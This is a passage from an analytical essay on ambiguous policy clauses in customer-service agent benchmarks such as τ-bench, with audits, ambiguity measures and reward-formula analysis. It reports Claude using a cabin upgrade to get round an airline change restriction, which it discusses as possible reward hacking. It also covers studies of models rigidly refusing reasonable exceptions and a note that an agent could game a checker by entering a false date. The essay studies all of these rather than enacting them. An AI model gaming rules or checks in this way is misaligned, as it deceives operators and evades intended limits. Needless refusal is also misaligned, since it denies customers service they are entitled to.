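In one run, GPT-5 followed the strict reading and decided that a certificate required a change, so it changed the flights and then sent the $150. The evaluation program recorded that the agent had taken both actions in the key, but the run still scored 0 because the new flights made the final database differ from the expected one. In its other three runs, GPT-5 sent no certificate. Mistral once sent a certificate without a change, but for $50, the amount for one passenger. Three of Kimi's four runs ended after repeated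 tool errors.

Suppose that Martin is eligible, has asked for compensation and would accept a change of flights. The agent's main options then compare as follows.

| Agent's action | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Score under the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the booking, sends $150 | Violation | Complies | 1 |
| Keeps the booking, sends nothing | Complies | Complies | 0 |
| Changes the booking, sends $150 | Complies | Complies | 0 |

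The only option that scores 1 is also the only one that breaks the policy on either reading.

The middle row points to a fault that Cao doesn't list, which is assuming that clear text always leads to one outcome. The key turns "can offer" into a duty, as the key for Noah Muller did in Task 2. Clarifying the order of events would not fix this. Cao's four tests are also unlikely to catch it, because they check for unclear text and "can offer" is clear.

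The answer key for Task 5 hardens the same permission into a ban. Mei Brown, a regular member, is flying business class on a delayed flight and falsely claims to be a gold member. The key rules out any compensation because she is a regular member, although business-class passengers also qualify. In one run, Kimi changed her flights and sent her a $200 certificate, the correct amount for four passengers, and scored 0. The clause permitted that certificate provided Brown had asked for compensation and agreed to the change. An agent trained on these three tasks would therefore have to treat the same "can" as a duty in two of them and a ban in the third.

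### Other auditors' readings

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited the answer keys of the original τ-bench before Cao did. One airline key it lists as wrong sends a $150 certificate without a change or cancellation, which matches Task 27. Cuadron and colleagues treat this as a plain error because they read the policy as requiring the change or cancellation first. In Cao's terms, that would make the key an annotation conflict, not a loophole. Their retail example is a key that exchanges an item for itself, which shows that a retail key can be wrong even where the policy is clear, since the policy forbids such exchanges.

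Cuadron and colleagues also measured how success depends on actions that change the database, such as cancelling a booking, by comparing the number of these actions in each run with the number in a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing look-up cut them by 19%. They conclude that agents fail at a few risky steps. However, part of this result comes from the grading, which compares databases and so also fails runs whose extra or missing changes the policy permits.

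Princeton's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) excludes 24 of the 50 airline tasks from its results, leaving 26, because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the reduced set gives the reasons for exclusion, including wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids, unclear task descriptions and travel dates already in the past. It also lists certificates issued "without required preconditions", a reason that again relies on the strict reading of the policy.

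The 13 agents on that page average 62.0% accuracy. Princeton also lists 13 agents for the full set, with an average of 44.4%. If these are the same agents, they passed only about 25% of the excluded tasks. The reduced set gives a fairer score but covers less of the policy. Training an agent only on the 26 tasks would drop any clause that applies only in the other 24.

Three groups have rejected the lenient certificate keys: Cuadron and colleagues, the Princeton researchers, and the maintainers of τ³-bench, the benchmark's next version. These are not independent endorsements of the strict reading, because Princeton's page links to *SABER* and the τ³-bench announcement gives particular credit to an audit from Amazon, where Cuadron and colleagues work. GPT-5 also applied the strict reading in all four runs of Task 2, but the original annotator did not, and neither did Mistral in two of its runs.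 Cao treats the disagreement between the annotator and the maintainers as evidence of ambiguity. It is some evidence, but annotators can also misread a clear sentence.

### Repairs without a change of policy

Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, repaired its tasks for τ³-bench instead of removing them. Cao compared the files and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed, including all seven affected ones. The wording of the airline and retail policies had not changed.

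Cao calculates that, if Sierra had picked 29 tasks at random, they would have included all seven affected tasks only 1.6% of the time. The calculation is right, but a more likely alternative to random choice is that both audits paid most attention to tasks that agents kept failing, which alone would produce some overlap.

Sierra removed the certificate from the keys for Tasks 2 and 27. It also told the simulated customer in Task 2 never to change or cancel the booking. Cao describes this as a way to make both readings give the same answer. The answers are still not quite the same, because on the lenient reading the agent may send a certificate, and the new key would score that 0. The repair is still an improvement, since sending nothing complies with both readings and the key no longer rewards an action that one of them forbids.

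Tasks 32 and 45 depend on whether a customer can upgrade from basic economy and then change the flights. In τ²-bench, neither customer asked for an upgrade, but the answer key for Task 32 included one and the key for Task 45 required the agent to refuse. Sierra kept both outcomes and rewrote the customers' instructions. The customer in Task 32 now asks for an upgrade and then a separate flight change, while the customer in Task 45 will "under NO circumstances" upgrade.

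Cao calls these opposite answers to the same question about the policy. They were opposite in τ²-bench, but after the repair both fit a single rule that allows the two steps when the customer asks for them. Cao proposes a similar rule, which would forbid the agent to suggest an upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly requests it. That rule gives the intended result in both tasks. The repaired tasks still don't settle what the agent should do for a customer who would happily upgrade but hasn't thought of it, so a new annotator who writes a task about such a customer will have to guess.

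Task 29 raises a question that seems more like Hart's. The customer has a round trip between Detroit and New York's LaGuardia airport and wants nonstop flights to Kennedy airport instead. The policy doesn't allow changes of destination. In the original key, the agent changes the flights directly, which seems to require treating the two New York airports as one destination. In the repaired key, the agent cancels and rebooks, which suggests that they are separate destinations. The policy doesn't define "destination", though the word's meaning is clear in most cases.

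### The cabin upgrade

Anthropic came across the upgrade question when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench. The benchmark expected the agent to refuse changes to basic economy flights. Claude noticed that the policy lets every customer change cabin and lets customers outside basic economy change their flights, so it upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights. The method also allowed a downgrade afterwards. In other cases, Claude cancelled the ticket and booked a new one. This behaviour lowered its score, and it appeared at several stages of the model's development even though Claude was not instructed to look for such routes.

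Anthropic gave two different assessments of the upgrade. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it "insightful (and legitimate)" and explains that the benchmark marked it as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. The announcement also concedes that clever routes around intended limits could, in other contexts, count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in an unintended way. The model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and safety, describes the upgrade as a result the policy was designed to prevent and as an example of the gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions.

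Which judgment is right depends on why the airline bans the changes, which the policy doesn't explain. If the airline wants to charge more for flexibility, a customer who pays for economy has bought that flexibility, but one who upgrades, changes the flights and then gets the money back for a downgrade has not. Both sequences follow the text, which illustrates Fuller's point that clear words may not settle a case unless the reader knows their purpose.

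Anthropic also wrote a corrected version of the airline tasks and submitted it to Sierra.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are level on the original tasks, but Opus 4.5 leads by more than 10 points on the corrected ones. A footnote in the same system card gives 67.9% for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. The corrections also fixed other problems in task set-up and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the change. Anthropic wrote the corrections and was testing its own models, so an independent check would be useful. However, Anthropic advises against using the original airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow a policy.

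Claude stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic clarified that the policy was meant to prevent every route to a change, not only direct changes. Anthropic gives no figures for this test, but the result suggests that a company can sometimes fix such a problem by adding a sentence about the policy's purpose, without listing every possible route.

### Measuring ambiguity with cases

Cao's audit depends on one person's judgment of which readings are defensible, and the disagreement over Task 27 shows that careful people judge differently. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) use such disagreement to measure ambiguity. Their method, DELTA, compares several versions of a policy by asking raters how each version applies to the same concrete cases.

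Each rater answers two yes-or-no questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? Let q be 1 if the rater answers yes to the first question and 0 otherwise, and let q′ be the same for the second. The rater's judgment is

x = (q + (1 − q′)) / 2

A case that is clearly allowed gets 1, a case that is clearly forbidden gets 0, and a case that the policy neither permits nor prohibits gets ½. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement about the case is

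d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

For each case, d is 0 when everybody gives the same definite answer and 1 when the average answer is exactly ½. The policy's DELTA score is the average of d over all cases.

Invented figures for the $50 certificate clause illustrate how this works. In each case, the customer has had a confirmed delay and asked for compensation.

| Case | Average judgment x̄ | Disagreement d |
|---|---|---|
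| Gold member keeps the booking, agent sends $50 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Agent sends the $50 first and changes the gold member's booking a minute later | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Agent sends $50 to a regular member in economy with no insurance | 0 | 0 |
| Gold member has changed the booking, agent sends nothing | 1 | 0 |

The clause would score 1.64 / 4 = 0.41. A developer could see the ambiguity behind Task 27 from the first row before anybody wrote a key. The discretion would not show up in the last row, because raters can agree completely that the agent may send nothing, and complete agreement counts as zero ambiguity. A pure discretion clause could therefore score as low as "within 30 days".

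A developer could still detect discretion from the raters' answers by comparing cases in pairs. If nearly all raters say the policy permits sending a particular customer a certificate, and nearly all say it also permits sending nothing, the clause leaves the agent a choice. Dong and colleagues don't propose this comparison, but it needs only one extra case for each situation.

A high disagreement score can have two causes. Raters may split into camps, half sure that the policy permits the case and half sure that it prohibits it. Or every rater may answer that the policy does neither, which also gives an average of ½ and a disagreement of 1. Dong and colleagues' formula separates disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater. A split suggests that the company has to choose between two readings, while shared indecision suggests that the policy is silent. Shared indecision could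 also mean that the case has nothing to do with the clause, so the choice of cases matters a great deal.

To test the method, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university policies on speech and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Thirty people rated each policy, with equal numbers of Republicans, Independents and Democrats. Each person received $6 for rating two policies, so the ratings for each policy cost $90. At that rate, checking one troublesome clause is affordable, but checking every sentence of a long manual would be expensive.

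A cheaper version uses language models to invent the cases and act as the raters. On the speech policies, its ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the human raters' ranking (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), which Dong and colleagues call moderate. It still did much better than asking a model to rate each policy's ambiguity directly. Dong and colleagues also built a second set of policies to expose the weakness of direct ratings. Some sounded clear but would divide people, and others sounded ambiguous but would not. Direct ratings put these policies in nearly the opposite order to DELTA's. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that someone could probably design a set that defeats their own method. Even so, a developer who wants a model's help should probably ask it how a clause applies to particular customers rather than whether the clause is ambiguous.

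Nobody has yet shown that DELTA predicts disputes in practice. Dong and colleagues cite a related result by Hall and Paschal, who had a language model score prediction-market contracts for clarity with a hand-built checklist. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that didn't, a reader could use the scores to pick out the disputed one about three times in four. This suggests people can find some dispute-prone wording in advance, though the checklist was specific to those contracts.

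DELTA scores have no absolute meaning, because they depend on the cases and raters. A retailer can't use a fixed cutoff, such as 0.4, to decide which clauses need human review. It would also learn little by comparing a baggage clause with a refund clause, since they need different cases. The method is better suited to comparing drafts of the same clause. An airline could score the certificate clause with and without Cao's additional sentence, using the same cases and its own service staff as raters. If the sentence works, disagreement about the customer who keeps the booking should fall towards zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss cases that no policy author would have anticipated, and these are the cases most likely to cause problems with an open-textured term such as "unused".

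## How language models decide when a policy leaves room for judgment

Agents have to act on a policy even when it has gaps. The language model behind an agent already has tendencies in such cases before training against a reward checker, and researchers have measured them in two situations. Models tend to be rigid when the written rule is clear but seems harsh on a particular customer, but erratic when the rule depends on a word like "unused" that doesn't settle the case.

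### Clear rules and sympathetic customers

A shirt company accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, put this case to people in the United States, and 72.7% said they would process the return. The language models they tested refused most of the time. OpenAI's o1, for example, reasoned that the shirt was not in its original condition and so did not qualify.

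The shirt was one of ten scenarios, each with a simple policy and a case that departed from it. Each scenario had six versions, which differed mostly in the size of that departure. In one scenario, a friend asks for flour costing no more than $10, and the cheapest bag costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. Each of the 303 participants saw every scenario once, in a randomly chosen version, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 versions. The 13 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Both people and models had to answer yes or no.

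| Case | People who made the exception |
|---|---|
| Flour one cent over the friend's limit | 92.3% |
| Running a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Immediate food stamps for a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Return of a shirt that arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Pizza delivery 0.01 miles outside the delivery area | 59.6% |
| Pizza delivery 15 miles outside the delivery area | 9.4% |

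DiSorbo and colleagues compared each developer's models, as a group, with the people. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than the people did in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. In many versions the models refused close to 100% of the time, even when the violation was tiny.

DiSorbo and colleagues also report that people refused less often as the violation got milder, while some models' refusal rates fell and then rose again. That contrast is partly due to how they ordered the versions. After seeing the answers, they reordered them so that people's refusals would fall from each version to the next. In the new order, people refused a family $51 over the income limit more often than one $76 over it, which is probably chance. The reordering doesn't affect the comparisons within each version.

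None of the ten policies contains a discretion clause or an open-ended exception, and the one about a late essay expressly rules out exceptions. A model that refuses is therefore following the policy it was given. In Schauer's terms, most of the people looked through the rule to its justification, while the models treated the rule as binding. The shirt scenario also leaves no room to interpret "original condition", because the prompt states that the shirt isn't in its original condition, although one could argue that a shirt that arrived torn is.

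The yes-or-no format makes the choice starker than in a shop, where an employee could ask for a photograph, send a replacement or call a supervisor.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways of bringing the models' decisions closer to people's. They first told four of the models to reason within an ethical framework based on consequences, duties or virtues, but this had little effect. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour at $10.01 under all three frameworks. Its stated reasons were, in turn, that the friend might be upset, that it had a duty to follow the instruction, and that paying the extra cent would show a lack of integrity.

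Asking a model to reason step by step helped slightly. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between its refusal rate and people's fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The number of versions with a statistically significant difference also fell, from 60 to 51, but this is weaker evidence because the sample sizes differed. DiSorbo and colleagues made 1,000 requests per version without the reasoning steps and only ten with them, and a smaller sample makes differences harder to detect.

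Fine-tuning (further training on example answers) worked much better. The examples were the participants' own yes-or-no answers, either alone or with the reasons they gave. Answers with reasons averaged about 18 words.

| Average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuned on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
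| Fine-tuned on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuned on explanations, then tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 answers with explanations than from 303 without them, but Gemini did slightly better without explanations. The paper's abstract calls explanations "critical", which is true only for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's fine-tuned results also cover only four or five scenarios, while Gemini's cover all ten, because OpenAI's platform rejected most of the training sets, apparently for content such as physical danger.

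The bottom row is the most interesting for a company, which can't collect examples for every case. Each of these models was trained on one scenario and tested on the other nine. To check whether the models had only learned to say yes more often, DiSorbo and colleagues shuffled the severity levels and compared the models' refusal rates with people's again. A model that had only become more lenient should match people's rates about equally well in any order. The correct order gave a closer match than the shuffled ones, so the models had learned something about which violations people excuse.

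It is less clear what the agents learned. In six of the ten scenarios, the versions differ only in an amount, such as miles, dollars or hours, so much of what carried over may be the idea that small overruns matter less than large ones. That would help with a fixed limit but not with an exception for "extenuating circumstances", where the agent has to compare a hospital stay with a jailed spouse.

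Gemini also came closer to people on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on. This is odd, and it suggests that differences of five or six points don't mean much. The human figures are also uncertain, because each version had about 50 people. Where opinion is evenly split, two groups of that size from the same population would differ by about 8 points on average.

### Evidence from newer models

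The participants answered in December 2024, and the newest models in the study date from 2025. No one seems to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026, though some recent work is relevant to it.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *ContextAdapt*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on professional rules about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. Some of these rules have recognised exceptions. A doctor, for instance, may withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient. On average, the models recommended the professionally appropriate action 95.9% of the time. Of the 107 scenarios, 24 tested exceptions, so even if every mistake fell on those 24, the models would have got more than four in five of them right. (Three of the tested models also served as the judges, although they didn't know whose answers they were grading.)

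So current models can apply an exception that a profession has written down, but *ContextAdapt* doesn't test whether they can make an unwritten one, as the torn shirt case requires. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found that raising the stakes of a scenario changed the models' scores by 10.3 points on average, although they had chosen stakes that didn't change which rule applied.

Two other results suggest that this rigidity persists. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) had users ask models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the requests. In most cases they discussed why the rule shouldn't apply, but they often refused anyway, much as GPT-4o could discuss the trivial cost of a cent and still not buy the flour. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) finds that, among sixty models, newer ones hold their position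 against an insistent user more often than older ones. Neither study had models apply a company's policy to a customer, so both are only indirect evidence about service agents.

### When the agent can ask a supervisor

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) let people and models escalate a case to a superior, as well as comply with a norm or make an exception to it. In each of its 1,200 business scenarios, the decision-maker knows the company's goal and a norm that gets in its way. In one scenario, a software company doesn't build custom features, but a large client will cancel its subscription unless it gets one. Variants of each scenario add a pressure to break the norm, such as an executive's private instruction not to lose the client or a bonus for keeping it. The scenarios cover four areas, including customer support.

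People were fairly strict here. Without added pressure, they complied in 71.8% of cases, made an exception in 10.9% and presumably escalated the remaining 17.3%. In the torn shirt case, by contrast, most people made the exception. The option of escalating to a supervisor may explain part of the difference, since it lets a person avoid both refusing the client and breaking the norm. The shirt company had also sent out damaged goods, whereas the software company owes its client nothing extra. The participants probably came from a different working culture as well, since the scenarios and prompts were in Japanese.

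The models fell into three groups. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's smaller open model gpt-oss complied in 65% to 71% of the unpressured cases, much as people did. Three other open models, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4, made exceptions in 68% to 76%. GPT-4.1-mini passed 79.8% of its cases to a superior.

The middle group suggests that models are not uniformly strict. The models in this group are small, and the prompt encouraged exceptions by listing them as an option and stating the business goal. A developer who writes "our goal is long-term customer loyalty" at the top of an agent's instructions may therefore get a more lenient agent than one who supplies only the rules.

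GPT-5 came close to the human total in these figures, but with a different mix of responses. It escalated 31.3% of the unpressured cases and complied in at least 65%, which leaves fewer than 4% for exceptions, about a third of the human rate. Under pressure, it escalated between 54% and 72% of cases. Kawarada and colleagues measure how closely a model resembles people by comparing these overall proportions, and GPT-5 scored 0.97 out of 1 in customer support. Two decision-makers can have the same proportions and still disagree about which norms to break, so a high score is weak evidence that GPT-5 would treat an individual customer as a person would.

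The people also disagreed among themselves. Seven of them judged each scenario, and their agreement was 0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kawarada and colleagues concluded that it would be wrong to treat the majority's choice as the correct answer.

### Returns under an ambiguous policy

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 return requests in which the model doesn't know what the rule requires, unlike in any of the experiments above. The requests are based on Amazon's published returns policy, which accepts goods in "original or unused condition" without defining either term. In one task, a customer has tested a pair of headphones for about two hours, used a charger once and left a laptop cover unopened. Amazon has already warned the customer about "abuse of the return service", another phrase with no stated threshold.

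The agent talks with a simulated customer, looks up the order with tool calls, and ends with one of seven outcomes, such as a full refund, a denial or a transfer to a human. The tasks have no answer key. Borkakoty and colleagues paired each task with ten customer personas and ran the 400 combinations on GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B.

All four models reached the same outcome in 4.2% of the combinations, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%. Borkakoty and colleagues also ran each model three times on 98 of the combinations to see how much of this variation was disagreement between models.

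| Two runs compared | Same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.6 | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6 | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 21.1% |

The 4.2% isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because four runs agree much less often than two. A rough chance level helps to interpret both. Over all the models, 34% of conversations ended in a full refund, 18% in a denial, 16% in a transfer, 13% in a partial refund, 8% with the customer giving up and 6% in a replacement, which leaves about 5% for refunds by gift card. The chance that two conversations picked at random have the same outcome is the sum of the squared shares:

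0.34² + 0.18² + 0.16² + 0.13² + 0.08² + 0.06² + 0.05² ≈ 0.20

The probability that four conversations would all agree by chance, given by the sum of the fourth powers, is about 1.5%. The models agreed only slightly more often than that. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed about as often as two conversations about unrelated returns. When GPT-5 dealt with the same customer and the same goods again, it handled the case the same way only about a third of the time.

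Several features of the design inflate the disagreement. Borkakoty and colleagues ran 60 candidate tasks three times each, then kept all 35 whose outcomes varied and only five others. The simulated customer also phrases things differently in each run, so the agent isn't always responding to the same conversation. Similar decisions can also get different labels. One printed example is labeled a full refund, although the agent accepted only one of the customer's three items. The same decision could reasonably have been labeled a partial refund in another run.

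In a smaller test, Borkakoty and colleagues took the 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench and replaced the benchmark's policy with one based on Ryanair's real policies. Over three runs, GPT-5's outcome varied in 46 of 100 scenarios, but merging outcome labels that meant nearly the same thing halved that to 23. GPT-4.1 varied in 16. The two models chose different outcomes in 47% of scenarios, so the disagreement isn't limited to Amazon's wording.

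People also disagree about which outcomes a policy leaves open. Three expert annotators read ten of the retail tasks in *DRIP-R* and marked every outcome that a service agent might plausibly choose. Each task had between three and five plausible outcomes, and the annotators marked exactly the same set only 10% of the time. This shows that the policy permits several outcomes, but experienced staff might still agree on which one to choose. *DRIP-R* has no data from such staff.

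### Who asks, and who answers

When a policy is unclear, an agent can be swayed by things that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's manner. Borkakoty and colleagues gave each simulated customer a score for five personality traits and checked whether the outcome favoured the customer or the company. Outcomes were slightly better for extraverted and neurotic customers (correlations of 0.077 and 0.109) and slightly worse for agreeable ones (−0.054). These correlations are tiny, and the 1,600 conversations behind them used only ten invented customers, so a quirk of one or two personas could produce them. If the effect is real, it rewards the customers who make the most fuss.

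The agent's own persona had a clearer effect. In all four models, agents instructed to be "direct" denied the most returns, and those instructed to be "very helpful" denied the fewest. What they did instead of denying a return depended on the model. The direct persona decides strictly by policy, while the very helpful one may bend small rules, so Borkakoty and colleagues were in effect telling some agents to be strict and others to be lenient. A company can shift how an agent uses its discretion with a sentence or two, and can also do so by accident when it asks for a friendlier manner.

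*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) reports that agents often committed to a goodwill gesture within the first two turns of a complaint, before the customer had explained much of what had gone wrong. Most models offered more for more serious failures, so they could tell a serious complaint from a trivial one, but they often didn't wait to find out which they had. An agent with this habit might offer the $50 certificate before the customer had asked for it or the agent had confirmed the delay.

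### Clearer text or a fixed outcome

Borkakoty and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the ambiguity. On 80 of the scenarios, they compared the original policy with two alternatives. One added text that resolved each ambiguity in the policy. The other put explicit constraints in the agent's prompt that required a particular resolution.

Borkakoty and colleagues found that the policy adherence score rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale when each ambiguity had a definite rule. The clarified text improved the average on every dimension they measured, and the hard constraints did worse than the clarified text on all of them. They think a fixed directive forces the agent into outcomes that contradict its own reasoning about the case. The experiment was small, but it fits Anthropic's experience with the airline loopholes, where explaining the policy's purpose was enough to change Claude's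 behaviour.

The 0.26 should be treated with caution because it depends on grades given by a model, GPT-5.4. To calibrate the grader, three people had scored a sample by hand, with two of them scoring each of 15 conversations. They gave the same score 23% of the time, and statistics that correct for chance put their agreement at about zero. Their scores were within one point of each other 72% of the time, but this is weak evidence of agreement. Two people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would be that close 52% of the time, or 78% if they used only 3, 4 and 5.

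The judge matched the human scores exactly 45% of the time and came within one point 84% of the time. Its scores were 0.33 higher on average, even though the human scores already leaned high because Borkakoty and colleagues used the higher score when two annotators still disagreed after discussion. Two other judge models ranked the conversations in a broadly similar order, but the one from Mistral gave an average of 4.63 for policy adherence, while the other judges gave about 2.6.

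Comparisons made by a single judge are therefore more trustworthy than the scores. The rise of 0.26 is larger than the variation between repeated runs (at most 0.11), so clearer text probably did help the models. It may also have helped the judge by giving it a definite rule to check against. Counting how often the models agreed after the clarification would avoid this problem, because the agents produce the outcomes, not the judge.

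### The same phrase in two experiments

Both main experiments use the phrase "original condition". When the prompt said that the torn shirt didn't meet this condition, the models refused almost regardless of the reason, but when they had to decide whether the headphones met it, the outcome varied from run to run. The agents in *DRIP-R* gave full refunds nearly twice as often as they denied returns, so they were not especially strict.

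A plausible explanation is that models base their decisions on whether the policy's wording allows an action. If the wording plainly forbids it, a good reason for doing it has little effect. If some reading allows it, the model can decide either way, and small differences in the conversation can change the decision. GPT-5 showed both patterns. It almost never broke a clear norm on its own authority in *GAIN*, and when cases were repeated in *DRIP-R*, it made the same decision in about a third of them.

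Differences in method explain some of the contrast. DiSorbo and colleagues set randomness to zero for ten of their 13 models, while Borkakoty and colleagues left it fairly high. DiSorbo and colleagues also asked for a single yes or no, which leaves fewer ways to differ than a long conversation with seven possible endings. Asking one question at a time seems to make models consistent even about open terms. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers varied much less than people's. They followed people's answers fairly well, though they differed significantly on 19 of the questions.

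A cleaner experiment would keep the customer and the format the same and change only the clause. One version could accept returns "only in original condition", another could add "exceptions for extenuating circumstances", and a third could say that staff "may accept" other returns. If models make exceptions when the policy explicitly allows them, they should refuse the torn shirt far less often in the second and third versions. This work doesn't include such a comparison, so how models treat an explicit "may" is still mostly a guess.

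The inconsistency would be hard for a customer to notice. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a model asked about a contested term tends to present one reading as correct and leave out the others. The owner of the headphones would hear that they are "used" or "unused", with a reason, but wouldn't learn that another conversation might have ended differently.

### Whether human leniency is the right target

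DiSorbo and colleagues treat people's answers as the ones models should give. This is reasonable when a company has sent out a torn shirt, because refusing to take it back is bad service and possibly unlawful. But the case for copying people is weaker than this example suggests.

The participants faced no consequences for being lenient. They earned $2.73 for about 11 minutes of work and didn't have to answer to a manager or stay within a refund budget. They also didn't have to worry about being lied to, because most of the scenarios state the sympathetic facts as true, whereas a real customer only claims that the shirt arrived torn. An agent that accepts every such claim teaches customers which claims to make, and some will make false ones, as Mei Brown does in τ²-bench by claiming gold membership. A company may reasonably prefer strictness here, for the reasons of distrust that Schauer gave.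 DiSorbo and colleagues agree that strictness can be right where an exception has legal consequences or affects many other people. Their own food-stamp scenario may be such a case, since a counsellor who approves a family over the income limit is breaking a public rule and spending public money.

People sometimes depart from rules out of self-interest rather than good judgment. In *GAIN*, people's share of exceptions rose from 10.9% to 20.1% when breaking the norm would bring the employee a bonus or a promotion. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss made almost no exceptions under the same pressure. A model trained to match people as closely as possible would have to learn to make these exceptions too.

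Matching people's refusal rates can also mean treating identical cases differently. A model that copied the participants exactly would accept 727 of every 1,000 identical torn shirts and arbitrarily refuse the other 273. An agent that accepted them all would treat every customer the same and agree with the majority each time, yet it would have a gap of 27.3 points on DiSorbo and colleagues' measure. For the pizza delivery just outside the boundary, always following the majority would produce a gap of 40.4 points, close to the average of GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. The measure shows that the original models were far too strict to be copying people, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better agent. With the randomness set to zero, the fine-tuned models mostly gave the same answer every time, which is probably what a company would want.

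Professionals might be a better guide than the public. DiSorbo and colleagues expect specialists to follow policy more closely, and think the same fine-tuning would work with specialists' answers. Existing models don't seem to give those answers on their own. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models rank homeless households by priority for services and compared the rankings with the households that caseworkers had helped. The rankings predicted the caseworkers' decisions poorly, and no better than the official scoring systems did. This suggests that experienced staff use knowledge that neither the forms nor the models capture, though it doesn't prove the caseworkers right.

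For a retailer, the nearest equivalent is the supervisors who already decide appeals. Fifty of their decisions with reasons, including refusals, would be about the amount of material that changed GPT-4o's judgments. These examples would teach the agent how lenient or strict the retailer wants to be, rather than how lenient the public would be.

A retailer that wants an open term read strictly has to define the strict reading. Models are generally strict about clear rules already, but not about a term like "unused", where the same model may refund one pair of tested headphones and refuse the next.

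## What an agent learns from a dropped or hardened clause

A service agent starts training with the habits of its underlying language model, and reinforcement learning changes them according to the reward checker's scores. A developer can therefore use the reward formula to predict much of the effect of dropping or hardening a clause before training the agent.

### Which action earns the most

Yu's formula, r = u − λv, gives 1 for a successful conversation (u) and subtracts λ for each tool call that breaks the checker's rules (v). Suppose the checker has the 30-day refund limit but lacks the exception for extenuating circumstances, and the customer who spent the month in hospital asks for a refund on day 45. The reward depends on whether the people who wrote the answer key remembered the exception.

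| Agent's action | Key includes the exception | Key lacks it too |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1 − λ | −λ |
| Refuses | 0 | 1 |

If the key lacks the exception, refusing always earns more. If the key includes it, refusing raises one part of the reward and lowers the other, and it earns more overall whenever λ is above 1.

An agent usually can't be sure that a customer's story is true. Suppose the key is right and the customer deserves the exception with probability p. The average reward is p − λ for refunding and 1 − p for refusing, so refunding earns more reward only if p > (1 + λ)/2. If the checker included the exception, it would count only undeserved refunds as violations, and the condition would be p > (1 + λ)/(2 + λ).

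| λ | How likely the story must be, exception in the checker | Exception dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | No refund ever pays |

Dropping the exception makes the agent require a more convincing story from customers if the penalty is small, and reject any story if the penalty is large.

Dropping a standard that stands alone has a simpler effect, because breaking it never changes v. Suppose that talking up the expensive flight helps customers decide and raises the success rate from 70% to 75%. Breaking the ban on subjective recommendations then raises average reward by 0.05, whatever the value of λ, so doubling the penalty for violations will not reduce the sales talk.

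When a developer hardens a threshold, an agent earns more if it learns a number that its instructions don't contain. If "shortly after delivery" has become seven days in both the checker and the key, accepting a damage report earns 1 on day seven and −λ on day eight, even if the day-eight customer spent the week waiting for the courier to reply. The agent can learn the boundary from enough scored conversations. If it also enters the date of the report, it can earn the full reward by entering a false one.

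### When every attempt scores the same

GRPO uses these rewards only to compare attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = r_i − r̄

where r̄ is the group's average reward. Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.

Program B, described earlier, enforces the limits of the $50 certificate and leaves the choice within them to the agent. Suppose the agent handles the eligible gold member eight times, sending $50 in five attempts and nothing in three, and the key accepts both endings. All eight attempts earn 1, which is also the average, so every advantage is 0. Training on this customer therefore doesn't change how often the agent sends certificates, even if it began by sending them to almost everyone who qualified.

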